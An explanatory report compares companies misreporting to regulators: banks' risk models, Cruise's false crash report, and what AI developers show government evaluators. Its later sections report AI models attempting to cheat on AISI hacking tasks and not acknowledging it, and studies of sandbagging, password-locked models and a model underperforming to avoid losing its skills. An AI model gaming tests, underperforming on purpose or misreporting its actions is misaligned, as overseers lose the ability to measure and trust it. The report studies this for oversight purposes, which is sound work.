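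In one other test, they left out the whole crisis, from the middle of 2007 to the end of 2009, and still allowed for differences between banks and quarters. The estimate was then no longer distinguishable from zero. They take this to mean that banks under-report most in a crisis, when capital is most expensive, as their theory predicts. But outdated risk models would produce the same pattern. The checks make a purely innocent explanation less likely, but data from sixteen banks in one crisis aren't enough to settle the question.

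A supervisor looking at a single bank can do better because it can ask what caused each exception. The 1996 Basel document lists some possible causes. The bank may have recorded an overseas office's positions wrongly, or its computer may be dividing by 250 when it should divide by 225. Prices that usually move together may have stopped doing so, or traders may have made a large losing trade after the model calculated the day's risk. These causes call for different responses, and all of them can occur without dishonesty.

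### The years when banks reported too much risk

In the ordinary years of 2002–2006, the banks that Begley and colleagues studied had about a seventh of the exceptions that accurate models would have produced. If banks always reported as little risk as they could get away with, they should have had more exceptions than accurate models would produce, even in those years. Begley and colleagues cite earlier work by Berkowitz and O'Brien (2002), which found that six large American banks also tended to overstate their VaR between 1998 and 2000.

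Begley and colleagues suggest that banks may have been avoiding the yellow zone, where they would face a higher multiplier and awkward questions. If so, the penalty worked, perhaps too well. There are also more mundane explanations. The Basel Committee warned in 1996 that counting fees as trading income could hide problems in a backtest, because steady fees offset some of the losses. And a model that is slow to update understates risk at the start of a crisis and overstates it afterwards, when its data still include the bad days.

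Overstatement in calm years is consistent with the finding about weak banks in a crisis, since a bank may overstate its risk while capital is cheap and stop when capital becomes scarce. But it shows that banks' risk figures aren't always too low. It also gives banks some room to lower those figures, because a bank with one exception a year can reduce its VaR somewhat without getting near five exceptions.

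### Choosing a softer model

In *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova studied how banks could lower their figures in practice. They read the reports of 17 large banks from 2002 to 2019 and recorded three choices that the rules left to each bank.

Banks could choose how to generate possible losses. In historical simulation, a bank applies past price movements to the positions it holds today. In Monte Carlo simulation, it uses past data to estimate how prices behave and then generates many random scenarios, including some that have never happened. Banks could also calculate a ten-day value at risk (VaR) directly or multiply a one-day figure by the square root of ten, about 3.16. They could use more than the required year of past prices.

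| Choice | Reported VaR compared with the alternative | Exceptions compared with the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo simulation | 10% higher | 57% fewer |
| Scaling up a one-day VaR | 13% higher | 70% fewer |
| More than one year of past prices | 50% higher | 38% more |

Banks with low equity were on average about 30% less likely to make the choices associated with higher VaR. None of the three choices had a meaningful effect on the chance of a higher multiplier, so banks could usually pick the option associated with lower VaR without a penalty. This fits the low number of exceptions in calm years.

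The 10% figure for Monte Carlo comes from the strictest comparison and is only weakly significant, because banks rarely switched methods. The 50% figure for longer data is less reliable. Only one bank in the sample, Morgan Stanley, ever changed the length of its data, so the estimate mostly compares different banks, which may differ in many other ways. The extra exceptions among banks with longer data came mainly from the crisis, when older and calmer prices made their models slower to react. Using longer data is therefore hard to call conservative, even if it raises VaR in quiet times.

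*Strategic Risk Modelling by Banks* (Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova, 2026), a later version of the study, partly addresses this problem. It reports that banks using a softer simulation method had higher actual market risk but reported less of it. If so, these banks didn't choose simpler models because their portfolios were simpler or safer.

Mariathasan and colleagues also collected 252 model changes that supervisors had approved. About 60% lowered the bank's capital requirement. JPMorgan's 2012 change might have done the same on a much larger scale. Weak banks were less likely than strong ones to move to a stricter model, but no more likely to move to a looser one. The researchers think that weak banks asked for looser models more often and supervisors turned them down. This is plausible, but the data include only approved changes, so nobody can tell from them how often banks asked.

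### Banks' ratings of their own loans

Since Basel II, the set of rules that came into use around 2007, banks with approval have also been able to use their own models for loans. The bank estimates how likely a borrower is to default, and a lower estimate reduces the capital it must hold. Errors in these estimates take longer to show up than errors in estimates for trades. But unlike trading data, loan data also show how the bank itself priced the same risk, because a bank normally charges more interest to a borrower it thinks is more likely to default.

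Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, studied individual loans in Germany, where banks moved their loans to the new system in stages. A bank might use its own estimates to set capital for some loans while using fixed weights for others not yet approved for the new system. This let the researchers compare estimates that affected capital with estimates that didn't. They found that banks systematically under-reported risk, and did so more when they had more to gain.

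In an early draft, Behn and colleagues put the gap between predicted and actual default rates at 0.5 to 1 percentage points. If a bank expected 10 out of 1,000 loans to default, 15 to 20 actually would. The financial crisis, which began soon after the reform and which few banks had forecast, could explain that gap, but it less easily explains the difference between the two groups of loans. According to Leitner and Yilmaz's summary of the draft, banks gave lower default estimates to the loans where the estimate determined how much capital the bank needed, yet those loans had higher interest rates and defaulted more often. The higher rates suggest that the banks knew these loans were riskier.

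In a 2014 study, Plosser and Santos compared large American banks' estimates of the chance of default on syndicated loans, which several banks make jointly to one company. Each bank makes its own estimate for the same borrower. According to Leitner and Yilmaz, Plosser and Santos found that banks with less capital gave lower chances of default for the same loan, and that these banks' estimates were less closely related to the loan's interest rate.

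Because the borrower is the same, safer customers can't explain a weak bank's lower risk estimates. The bank might have different information about the company, but then weak banks should be too pessimistic as often as too optimistic. A better innocent explanation is that optimism leads to low capital, rather than the reverse. Managers who are optimistic by nature may rate borrowers generously and also see little need for capital. The poor match between risk estimates and interest rates is some evidence against this, although an optimistic bank that joins a syndicate has to accept a rate that others helped to set.

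The German evidence is probably the most persuasive because it compares what banks told the regulator with what they charged their customers. The trading studies depend more on a few banks and one crisis. None of these studies can show that a particular report was a lie. A tendency to under-report risk across many banks may come from a few that cheat, or from many that resolve honest doubts in the direction that saves money.

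Begley and colleagues suggest that supervisors compare each bank's exceptions with those of other banks in the same quarter. If the average bank has two exceptions during a market panic and one has nine, the panic alone doesn't explain the difference. They also suggest a penalty that rises as the bank and the industry become shorter of capital, because banks are then more tempted to under-report. The comparison would miss under-reporting if every bank did it at the same time. This may be a growing problem, because Mariathasan and colleagues found that banks' modelling choices have become more alike.

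## Cruise's report of a robotaxi crash in 2023

The bank studies couldn't prove any single report false, but in November 2024 the driverless-taxi company Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation of a crash in San Francisco (Claims Journal, 2024). The report left out that one of Cruise's cars had dragged an injured woman about 20 feet. This is probably the first well-documented case of a company giving a regulator a false report about its own AI-driven system.

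General Motors owned about 80% of Cruise. Most of the detail in this section comes from a report that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and filed with a California regulator in January 2024 (Cruise, 2024). The lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors.

### The crash

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman crossing the road against the signal, and its driver fled. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a Cruise car with nobody inside. The Cruise car hit her at about 19 miles an hour, ran over her and stopped. It then drove about 20 feet further with her underneath, reaching nearly 8 miles an hour before stopping again.

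Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, traced the second movement to a mistake about where the woman was. The car's sensors tracked her poorly in the last moments before the impact, and the software classed it as a side collision. After a frontal collision the car should have made an emergency stop, but after a side collision it was programmed to pull over. It was already in the outermost lane, but a map error kept the software from recognising this.

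Exponent thought that a human driver would probably have hit the woman too, but that an attentive one would have found out what had happened before driving on. Cruise therefore had a good defence for the collision, but not for dragging her afterwards.

### What Cruise knew by early morning

The first news stories blamed Cruise's car and didn't mention the Nissan. Within minutes of the crash, Cruise had a 14-second video that proved those stories wrong. One executive wrote "We are drowning" as he and his colleagues spent the night trying to correct the story.

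At 3:45 a.m. Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, told colleagues in an online channel of 77 people that after the collision the car had moved with the woman beneath it. More than a hundred people attended a 6:00 meeting where the dragging was discussed, and at 6:28 staff received a link to a 45-second video from nine cameras that showed it. Senior leaders discussed the dragging at 6:45 and decided not to change what Cruise was telling the press. Well into the afternoon, staff were still giving reporters a statement that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian", although senior members of the communications team knew by then that this was false.

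Some people may have known sooner. A contractor at the scene had photographed a trail of blood along the car's path. Fortune (2024) noted that the investigation could not establish exactly what Cruise's remote assistance team, which monitored the cars from Arizona, saw that evening. One member of the team said in an internal interview the following week, "You could see and hear the bumps." Quinn Emanuel learned of two such witnesses only after Cruise had laid off many of its staff. One declined an interview and the other didn't reply.

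### Letting the video speak for itself

Cruise briefed its main regulators and several city agencies on 3 October. The regulators were the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and two California bodies that issue permits for driverless taxis.

| Authority | What Cruise told or showed it on 3 October | When it received or saw the full video |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | 10:30 a.m.: a summary without the dragging, and a video that kept cutting out | 1:40 p.m. the same day |
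| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | 11:30 a.m.: a summary without the dragging, and a video (the two sides disagree about which one) | 13 October |
| California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) | About 12:30 p.m.: a phone call that left out the dragging | 19 October |
| San Francisco's transport agency, police and fire department | 3:30 p.m.: the full video, without interruption | At the meeting |

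Cruise usually played regulators a video of an accident and then answered their questions, an approach employees described as letting the "video speak for itself". Officials had to discover the most important fact on their own, in footage they were seeing for the first time. They had no particular reason to study what happened after the collision, and Cruise employees recalled that some DMV officials were too shocked to watch all of it.

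According to notes of a planning meeting that morning, Cruise's deputy general counsel called the car's movement the "Biggest issue candidly", and the team prepared an answer in case anyone at NHTSA asked about it. In an email before the meeting, NHTSA had in effect already asked, by requesting information on how the car was controlled after the impact as well as before it.

Wood then played the video from his home computer, but his poor internet connection made it freeze or go blank. At least two participants recalled that he once paused it after the first impact to take questions and never restarted it. The NHTSA officials left without learning about the dragging. A Cruise lawyer who had been at the meeting told a colleague that the video had cut out before the car started moving again. He expected NHTSA to have questions once it received the complete version. His message is good evidence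 that Cruise did not expect to keep the dragging secret from NHTSA, but it also shows he knew the agency hadn't yet seen the dragging.

The DMV insisted that the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped. All but one of the Cruise employees at that meeting said that Wood had played the full video, and a search of his computer didn't settle it. Quinn Emanuel thought that Wood probably had played the full video, but that the bad connection may well have kept the DMV from seeing the end. Two people who weren't at the meeting told the lawyers they had heard that a Cruise participant was relieved when the DMV didn't ask about the dragging, and in one version said "we dodged a bullet".

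Cruise and the CPUC also disagreed about whether Cruise had offered to show the video. The Cruise employee who made the phone call said he had offered and the CPUC's analyst had declined. She swore he had not, but internal messages from before the dispute give his account some support.

At 3:30 p.m. the connection worked, and San Francisco's officials immediately noticed the car moving. They watched the video up to half a dozen times. One asked whether the woman was underneath the car as it moved, and Cruise said yes. A Cruise employee who was also seeing the video for the first time compared the moment to a "jolt of lightning".

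Wood had now shown the video to several groups of officials, and only the group that could see it clearly had asked about the dragging, so Cruise could have concluded that the others had missed it. Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video by then, but nobody at the company called NHTSA or the DMV to explain what was in it.

### The written report

Cruise had to report the crash to NHTSA in writing within a day and update the report after ten days. NHTSA's form required "a written description of the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Cruise left the drafting to a paralegal, who told Quinn Emanuel that he didn't know about the dragging.

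The people who received his draft did know. One was the deputy general counsel, who had called the movement the biggest issue a few hours earlier and whose approval Cruise's policy required. Another was the lawyer who had noticed the video cutting out. Cruise changed the draft to say that the Nissan had "deflected" the woman instead of "launching" her, but nobody discussed adding that the Cruise car had dragged her. The company filed the report at 2:37 p.m., about an hour after sending NHTSA the full video.

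The second report looks more like a misunderstanding. The paralegal asked colleagues for any updates on the incident, particularly on the woman's condition. One replied that there were none, referring only to her condition. The paralegal thought the answer covered the whole incident and told NHTSA that nothing had changed. No lawyer checked the report.

On 13 October, an NHTSA official told Cruise that the dragging worried the agency and that Cruise had failed to mention it at the first meeting. Cruise still took three weeks to correct its written account. One of its lawyers thought a correction was unnecessary because the company was about to describe the car's movement in a recall notice. General Motors pressed for the correction, and Cruise's chief legal officer ordered it. The corrected report of 3 November described the car "pulling the individual forward".

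Some employees said they had understood the form to cover only the collision. The words "post-crash details" make that reading hard to accept, but Cruise may have habitually reported too little. According to NHTSA's September 2024 *Consent Order* with Cruise, the company reviewed its earlier reports and had to add details about its driving software to four of them, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries. This makes it less likely that Cruise invented a narrow reading of the form to hide the dragging, but it also means NHTSA had been getting incomplete reports for some time.

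### Did Cruise mean to deceive?

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence it had seen did not establish that anyone at Cruise intended to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Its main argument was that Cruise was unlikely to have tried to hide the dragging from the DMV while sending the video to NHTSA and playing it to city officials, since they could all talk to one another.

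This is a strong argument against a company-wide cover-up, but a weaker one against the possibility that some employees hoped nobody would ask. Quinn Emanuel's clients were Cruise and General Motors, and the firm interviewed no regulators, so it relied mostly on one side's memories. Cruise accepted the report's conclusions, according to *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* (Hill, 2024).

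Ten months later, Cruise admitted prosecutors' charge that it had given NHTSA a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence the investigation", according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The company also accepted responsibility.

The prosecutors and Quinn Emanuel disagree less than they seem to. The U.S. Attorney's Office accepted that Cruise employees had tried to show NHTSA the dragging and that technical problems had stopped them. But it charged Cruise over the written report, and a bad internet connection can't explain why that report omitted the dragging. Quinn Emanuel attributed the omission to Cruise's lawyers, who had misunderstood the form and barely supervised the paralegal.

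The prosecutors' announcement doesn't identify anyone at Cruise who had the criminal intent. Cruise admitted the charge in a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors set the charge aside for three years but can revive it if the company breaks the terms. Such an offer gives a company a good reason to admit a charge it might have fought in court, and no judge or jury tested the evidence. Even so, Cruise's admission goes further than JPMorgan's in 2013, which did not cover what the bank had told its supervisor.

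Dan Luu, who published a condensed version of the Quinn Emanuel report, wrote that the conduct it condemned was normal in technology companies and that Cruise was probably more open than most large ones. If he is right, the case is a warning about frontier AI developers, many of which share that culture and have even less experience with regulators.

### Fines, permits and the end of the business

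The fines totaled about $2.1 million, which was small for a company of Cruise's size. Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and the federal prosecutors $500,000. It offered the CPUC $75,000 but eventually paid $112,500 (see also SFist, 2024). NHTSA also required at least two years of regular reports on Cruise's operations, software updates and traffic violations.

Losing its permits hurt Cruise much more. On 24 October 2023 the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless operations in California. The DMV said the car's behaviour suggested that Cruise's vehicles couldn't respond safely to accidents involving pedestrians, and that Cruise's failure to disclose the movement had made it harder to judge their safety. Within days Cruise paused driverless service in every city, and it then recalled the driving systems of 950 vehicles. By January 2024 it had cut 24% of its workforce, and eleven employees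 who had some part in the briefings had left.

Cruise resumed testing in Arizona in 2024 with safety drivers, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. That December, General Motors announced it would stop funding the robotaxi business. The misreporting doesn't fully explain this decision, because robotaxis were expensive to develop and the crash alone had given the DMV a reason to suspend the permits.

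### Why the dragging came out

The car had recorded the crash with nine cameras, and Cruise gave NHTSA the recording before it filed the false report, so NHTSA could compare the report with the recording.

The crash also happened on a public street. Firefighters had to free the woman from under the car, police investigated, and bystanders posted videos online. One Cruise engineer pointed out that even someone without technical training could compare footage from before the impact with a bystander's video of where the car ended up, and see that it had moved. On 6 October, *Forbes* published what seems to be the first public report of the dragging, after a San Francisco politician told its reporter about it.

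Finally, Cruise had described the same crash to several authorities, and they shared information with each other. The DMV wrote in its suspension order that it had learned of the car's second movement from another government agency. If the DMV had been Cruise's only regulator, it might have taken longer to find out.

Most of this is missing when a dangerous capability exists only inside a company. Suppose a developer's staff discover that an unreleased AI model can break into well-defended computer networks. Their test logs may record this as fully as Cruise's cameras recorded the crash, but there is no victim, firefighter or bystander with a phone. Perhaps only one agency, or none, receives a report. In 2026, some frontier developers did not report promptly even when harm occurred outside the company.

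Logs of a model's tests would be the closest equivalent to Cruise's video, and a regulator could reasonably require developers to keep them and hand them over. But the developer would also have to point out what mattered in them. NHTSA and DMV officials did not learn the most important fact from their first briefings on a 45-second video, and the logs for a single model can run to thousands of pages.

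## What AI developers show government evaluators before a release

Outsiders can't observe an unreleased AI model, so government evaluators, AISI in Britain and CAISI in the United States, test some models before the public can use them. An evaluator with access to a model can observe its behavior directly, which a bank supervisor can't do with the risk behind a value-at-risk (VaR) figure. But the developer decides which model to hand over and controls many of the conditions that determine how much the evaluator can learn.

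### The steps of a test

The developer first chooses which version of the model to share. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as it changes during training. A checkpoint from a month before release may be weaker than the finished model, and an evaluator who receives only one copy has nothing to compare it with. American officials seem to have considered this problem. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that in August 2026 they encouraged companies to share versions as close to public release as possible.

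The next decision is which safeguards to leave on during testing. Released models usually refuse some requests, and separate filters called classifiers block others. Testing with these safeguards on measures what an ordinary user could get out of the model, while testing with them off comes closer to measuring what the model could do for someone who stole it or found a way past the filters. AISI can switch off developers' cyber classifiers as a "trusted testing partner", and in one set of tests it also gave the models internet access, because a human attacker would have it. Developers can go further and supply a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual safety filters. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) notes that company insiders may use such versions.

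Developers can give the US government access to a model for up to 30 days, with no minimum, under an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026. Delaney and colleagues point out that OpenAI gave the nonprofit evaluator METR three weeks with GPT-5 before releasing it in 2025.

Evaluators bring their own tests, and hard ones take a long time to build. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, a simulated company network that a model has to break into. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved this test, AISI's hardest, in just over five hours the first time AISI used it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. An evaluator that started designing such a test only when the model arrived could not finish it in 30 days.

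Government evaluators also need background information, such as which tools get the best results from the model. The model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working through a problem, is useful too. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of one part of its analysis because the researchers lacked full access to those models' reasoning.

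AISI regularly publishes evaluation results and names the models. In the United States, the process for measuring models' hacking ability is classified. Under the White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), officials share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

### What the law requires

No US federal law requires developers to submit models for testing before release. CAISI's programme began with agreements that its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, made with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, these gave the agency access to major new models before and after release but did not provide for public transparency about the tests. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced similar agreements with Google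 DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (AI Law Wiki, 2026).

The June order added a second route, run mainly by security agencies. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence, and it gives no specifics on safety testing (Insurance Journal, *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order*, 2026).

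Officials put the specifics in a separate framework, which they finished in early August but had not published by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Sources told Axios that the framework covered closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but did not clearly define either term. It left out open models, which anyone can download. Companies could not scan or photograph the final text when the White House presented it at an August meeting, and were relying largely on memory, according to a later Axios *Scoop* (2026).

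What a developer shows government evaluators before a release is a poor basis for judging whether the company has been candid. A national bank has a known form to fill in and faces fines for a false one, but a developer that gives the NSA a weak checkpoint may not have broken any rule, and outsiders couldn't tell if it had. However, a general federal law makes it a crime to knowingly make a materially false statement to a government agency, even in a voluntary programme.

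Another objection, raised by Mingyan Liu in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), is that the NSA both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so technical experts outside government can't catch its mistakes. Liu proposed having federally funded research centres check the NSA's work, since they don't depend on developers for money. The NSA wanted access to "all" models, but in August its deputy director would not name the participating companies, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026).

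Since June, the government has gained more promises than new legal powers. On 29 September, six technology companies signed a one-page White House accord, agreeing to internal controls, outside audits and oversight by their boards. The accord is voluntary and suggests only that turning these steps into law may make sense "over time", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, a bill that includes independent evaluation. In November, Senator Maggie Hassan, who will chair the Senate's homeland security committee in the new Congress, promised an early hearing and possible mandatory pre-release testing, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock*.

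CAISI has become weaker, or at least less public. Days after the June order, the administration reportedly asked it to stop publishing its model assessments, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*. Two former officials said in Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that by November it had no permanent head and officials had asked its staff to report informally to the White House. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

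CAISI has still made some of its work public. In October it issued voluntary guidance on incidents during training and testing, together with the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Late in July, AISI also listed a joint assessment with CAISI of Kimi K3, which found that the model trailed the leading American closed models at hacking. But Kimi K3 is Chinese, so the public can learn little from this assessment about how openly CAISI would report a worrying result from an American developer's model.

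Britain also relies on cooperation, because no law requires developers to give the AI Security Institute a model before release. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes a flexible approach that focuses on how people use AI.

### Accurate results that reveal little

A test score can give a poor idea of how dangerous a model is even when the developer and evaluator run the test honestly and report the score correctly. The table shows how many of 40 hacking exercises an invented developer's models would solve on average under different conditions. In this example, all the exercises are equally hard, and a model solves an exercise if any of its attempts succeeds.

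| What the evaluator tests | Chance of success per attempt | Attempts at each exercise | Exercises solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release version, filters on | 2.5% | 1 | 1 |
| Earlier checkpoint, filters off | 5% | 1 | 2 |
| Release version, filters off | 10% | 1 | 4 |
| Release version, filters off | 10% | 10 | 26 |
| Stronger internal model, filters off | 20% | 10 | 36 |

A developer could truthfully report any of these numbers. In practice, extra attempts help less than this, because a model will fail some exercises however often it tries. But a patient, well-funded attacker will use the conditions that work best, so a result from a single attempt can badly understate the threat.

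Too little time can also make results falsely reassuring when a single run lasts many hours, because the evaluator can complete only a few. If there is time for 20 runs, a model that succeeds in 10% of runs would fail all of them about 12% of the time. An attacker who made 50 attempts with that model would almost certainly succeed at least once.

The best-known case of a developer submitting a different version of a model from the one it released involved a commercial leaderboard. In April 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, which looked better than the released one, on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. LMArena later said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to human voters. No developer is publicly known to have deliberately given AISI or CAISI a weaker checkpoint, but so little is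 published about the American tests that such a case might never become public.

There is better evidence that elicitation changes results, though nobody has shown that a developer exploited this in a government test. AISI described its Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling" because it thought the models could probably do more than it had observed. But the simulated network had no human defenders, which made the task easier than attacking a real company, whose staff might have stopped the models.

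The stronger models that companies use internally can stay private for weeks or months. Anthropic used an early version of Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, internally from 24 February 2026 and announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its launch. Delaney and colleagues, who collected these dates, warn that companies may keep models that speed up AI research private for longer, to avoid helping competitors.

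A company has to test a model before releasing it, so a delay between internal use and release isn't evidence of concealment. But it does mean that officials who ask for versions close to release see what customers are about to get, when the company's staff may already have been using something similar for weeks. California now requires developers to report on their internal models, and these reports are meant to cover some of this period.

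### Models that cheat on tests

A model that cheats can get an inflated score even when the evaluator has plenty of time, full access and a cooperative developer. AISI defines cheating as reaching a goal through a shortcut that the rules prohibit or that falls outside the task. For example, in a hacking exercise a model might look up the answer online instead of working it out. AISI does not assume that such a model intends to deceive anyone.

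In July 2026 AISI reported that all five models it analysed had attempted to cheat on its cyber tasks. Each model had 475 runs, and *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives the rates.

| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
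| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

AISI used another AI model to search the records for cheating. That model may have missed some, so AISI treats the cheating rates as minimums. The differences among OpenAI's three models could easily be due to chance. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less, and it suspects that how a developer trains a model has a large effect.

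These are attempts, and the concern about inflated scores depends mostly on how many succeed unnoticed. AISI's staff read the records before publishing a capability result, and to the best of their knowledge no published score includes successful cheating. But the checking takes time, and AISI expects it to become harder as models improve. CAISI has met the same problem, which Hamin and Edelman discuss in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* on its research blog.

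When AISI asked models about their attempts to take forbidden actions, the models did not consistently acknowledge them and described them as wrong less than half the time. Some models may have misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning was also unreliable evidence, because it often omitted the forbidden action. In a few cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

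### One model, several scores

An evaluator that finds cheating still has to decide how to score it. METR measures a model by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR put GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. METR did not consider the figures robust.

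The scoring rule can have a large effect. In a hypothetical test, a model makes 100 attempts at tasks that would take a person 16 hours. It succeeds honestly in 40, fails honestly in 30 and cheats in 30.

| How the evaluator scores cheating | Success rate | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure | 40 of 100, or 40% | About 9 hours |
| Discards the run | 40 of 70, or 57% | About 24 hours |
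| As a success | 70 of 100, or 70% | About 50 hours |

To convert a success rate into a time horizon, the evaluator has to estimate how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The last column uses an assumed drop of two-fifths in the odds of success (the ratio of successes to failures) each time task length doubles. If the odds fell more slowly, the three estimates would be even further apart.

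Counting a cheating run as a failure is reasonable because the model didn't do what the evaluator asked. But this rule gives the lowest figure, which may understate the model's ability, since it might have succeeded honestly if the shortcut had been unavailable. Discarding the runs avoids guessing, but if models cheat mostly when they are stuck, it removes the tasks they would have failed. Counting cheating as success is the hardest rule to defend as a measure of skill, although a model that gets around its restrictions has shown an ability that safety evaluators should care about.

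The software that connects a model to a test, called a harness, can change a score just as much. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles called ARC-AGI-3, published two results for GPT-6 Astra on the same day. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that used features OpenAI had designed to manage what information the model keeps available during a long task.

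The foundation considers the lower score the fair one for comparing Astra with other models, since they all use the same standard harness. The higher score is probably more useful to a government evaluator worried about what a model could do at its best, because determined users will also build or buy a good harness. OpenAI said that Astra "saturates" the test, which is true only with the second harness.

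A developer choosing among such figures is in a similar position to a bank choosing a risk model. JPMorgan's new model halved the measured risk of an unchanged portfolio, and METR's highest estimate for an unchanged AI model was about 24 times its lowest. A bank nearly always benefits from reporting lower risk, whereas a developer's incentives conflict. It wants high scores to attract customers and investors, but a high score on a dangerous task may require expensive safeguards or delay a release. It could truthfully advertise a model's score with the best harness and give the regulator its score with a basic one.

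An evaluator can make this harder by fixing the scoring rule and the harness before it sees any results, and by publishing the alternatives afterwards, as METR and the ARC Prize Foundation did. Running the old and new VaR models side by side would have given JPMorgan's supervisor a similar comparison, though such a comparison doesn't show which number is right.

### Sandbagging by a model or by its developer

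Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance, which makes a model look less capable, whereas cheating makes it look more capable. People use the term both when a developer arranges for its model to do badly in front of a regulator and when the model does badly without anyone at the company wanting it to. Only the first would be dishonest reporting by the company.

Early experiments showed that both were technically possible. Van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *AI Sandbagging*, instructed GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects, and the models did so while still answering ordinary questions well. The researchers also trained models to hide particular knowledge unless the user supplied a password. A dishonest developer could use this method to give an evaluator a model that appeared to lack knowledge of biology, while its own staff used the password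 to access that knowledge.

These models were doing what researchers had told or trained them to do. Later in 2024, in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research gave models an arithmetic test and access to documents saying that a high score would lead to the removal of their arithmetic skills. Some models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then scored lower, although nobody had told them to fail. The researchers built the situation to see whether this could happen, so the result doesn't show how often models underperform in ordinary tests.

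In 2025 a group including AISI researchers tested whether evaluators could detect sandbagging, in which a model secretly underperforms. For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues had one team prepare five models, some of which sandbagged under certain conditions. A second team could not reliably identify which ones. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct demonstration restored its full performance, but the same training sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

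That last finding is a problem for anyone trying to catch a dishonest developer, but it helps with measuring capability, because an evaluator can find out what a model can do without knowing why it first did badly. Getting enough access is difficult, since the developer has to let the evaluator train a copy of the model, which is a much bigger request than letting officials send it questions.

No developer is publicly known to have locked a model's abilities in a government test. If one did, an investigator probably couldn't tell from the test results alone whether the developer had locked the model, the model had underperformed on its own, or the evaluator had used it badly. The investigator would want internal records, like the traders' spreadsheet at JPMorgan. The most useful would be the company's own scores for the same model, with the dates on which staff saw them.

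### What model reports tell readers about chemical and biological tests

Developers usually publish a model report, often called a system card, when they release a model. For most readers, it is the only account of how the company tested whether the model could help with chemical or biological weapons. Nobody can safely test this directly, so developers use substitutes, such as expert-written questions or trials in which people plan laboratory work with and without a model's help. The improvement from using the model is called uplift.

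A model's uplift depends on what it is compared with. Suppose people working alone score 30 out of 100 on a planning exercise, people with last year's model score 45, and people with the new one score 50. The new model's uplift is 20 points compared with no AI, but only 5 compared with last year's model. A developer that reported only the 5 would be accurate, but readers wouldn't learn that last year's model had already added 15 points.

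Anthropic included both comparisons in a virology protocol trial for the Mythos Preview system card. According to Delaney and colleagues, it also used a helpful-only version of the model, so refusals were less likely to hide the model's knowledge. This is a good design because a low score can't be attributed to ordinary safety training. A reader would still need to know how many people took part, how skilled they were, how long they had and who graded the work.

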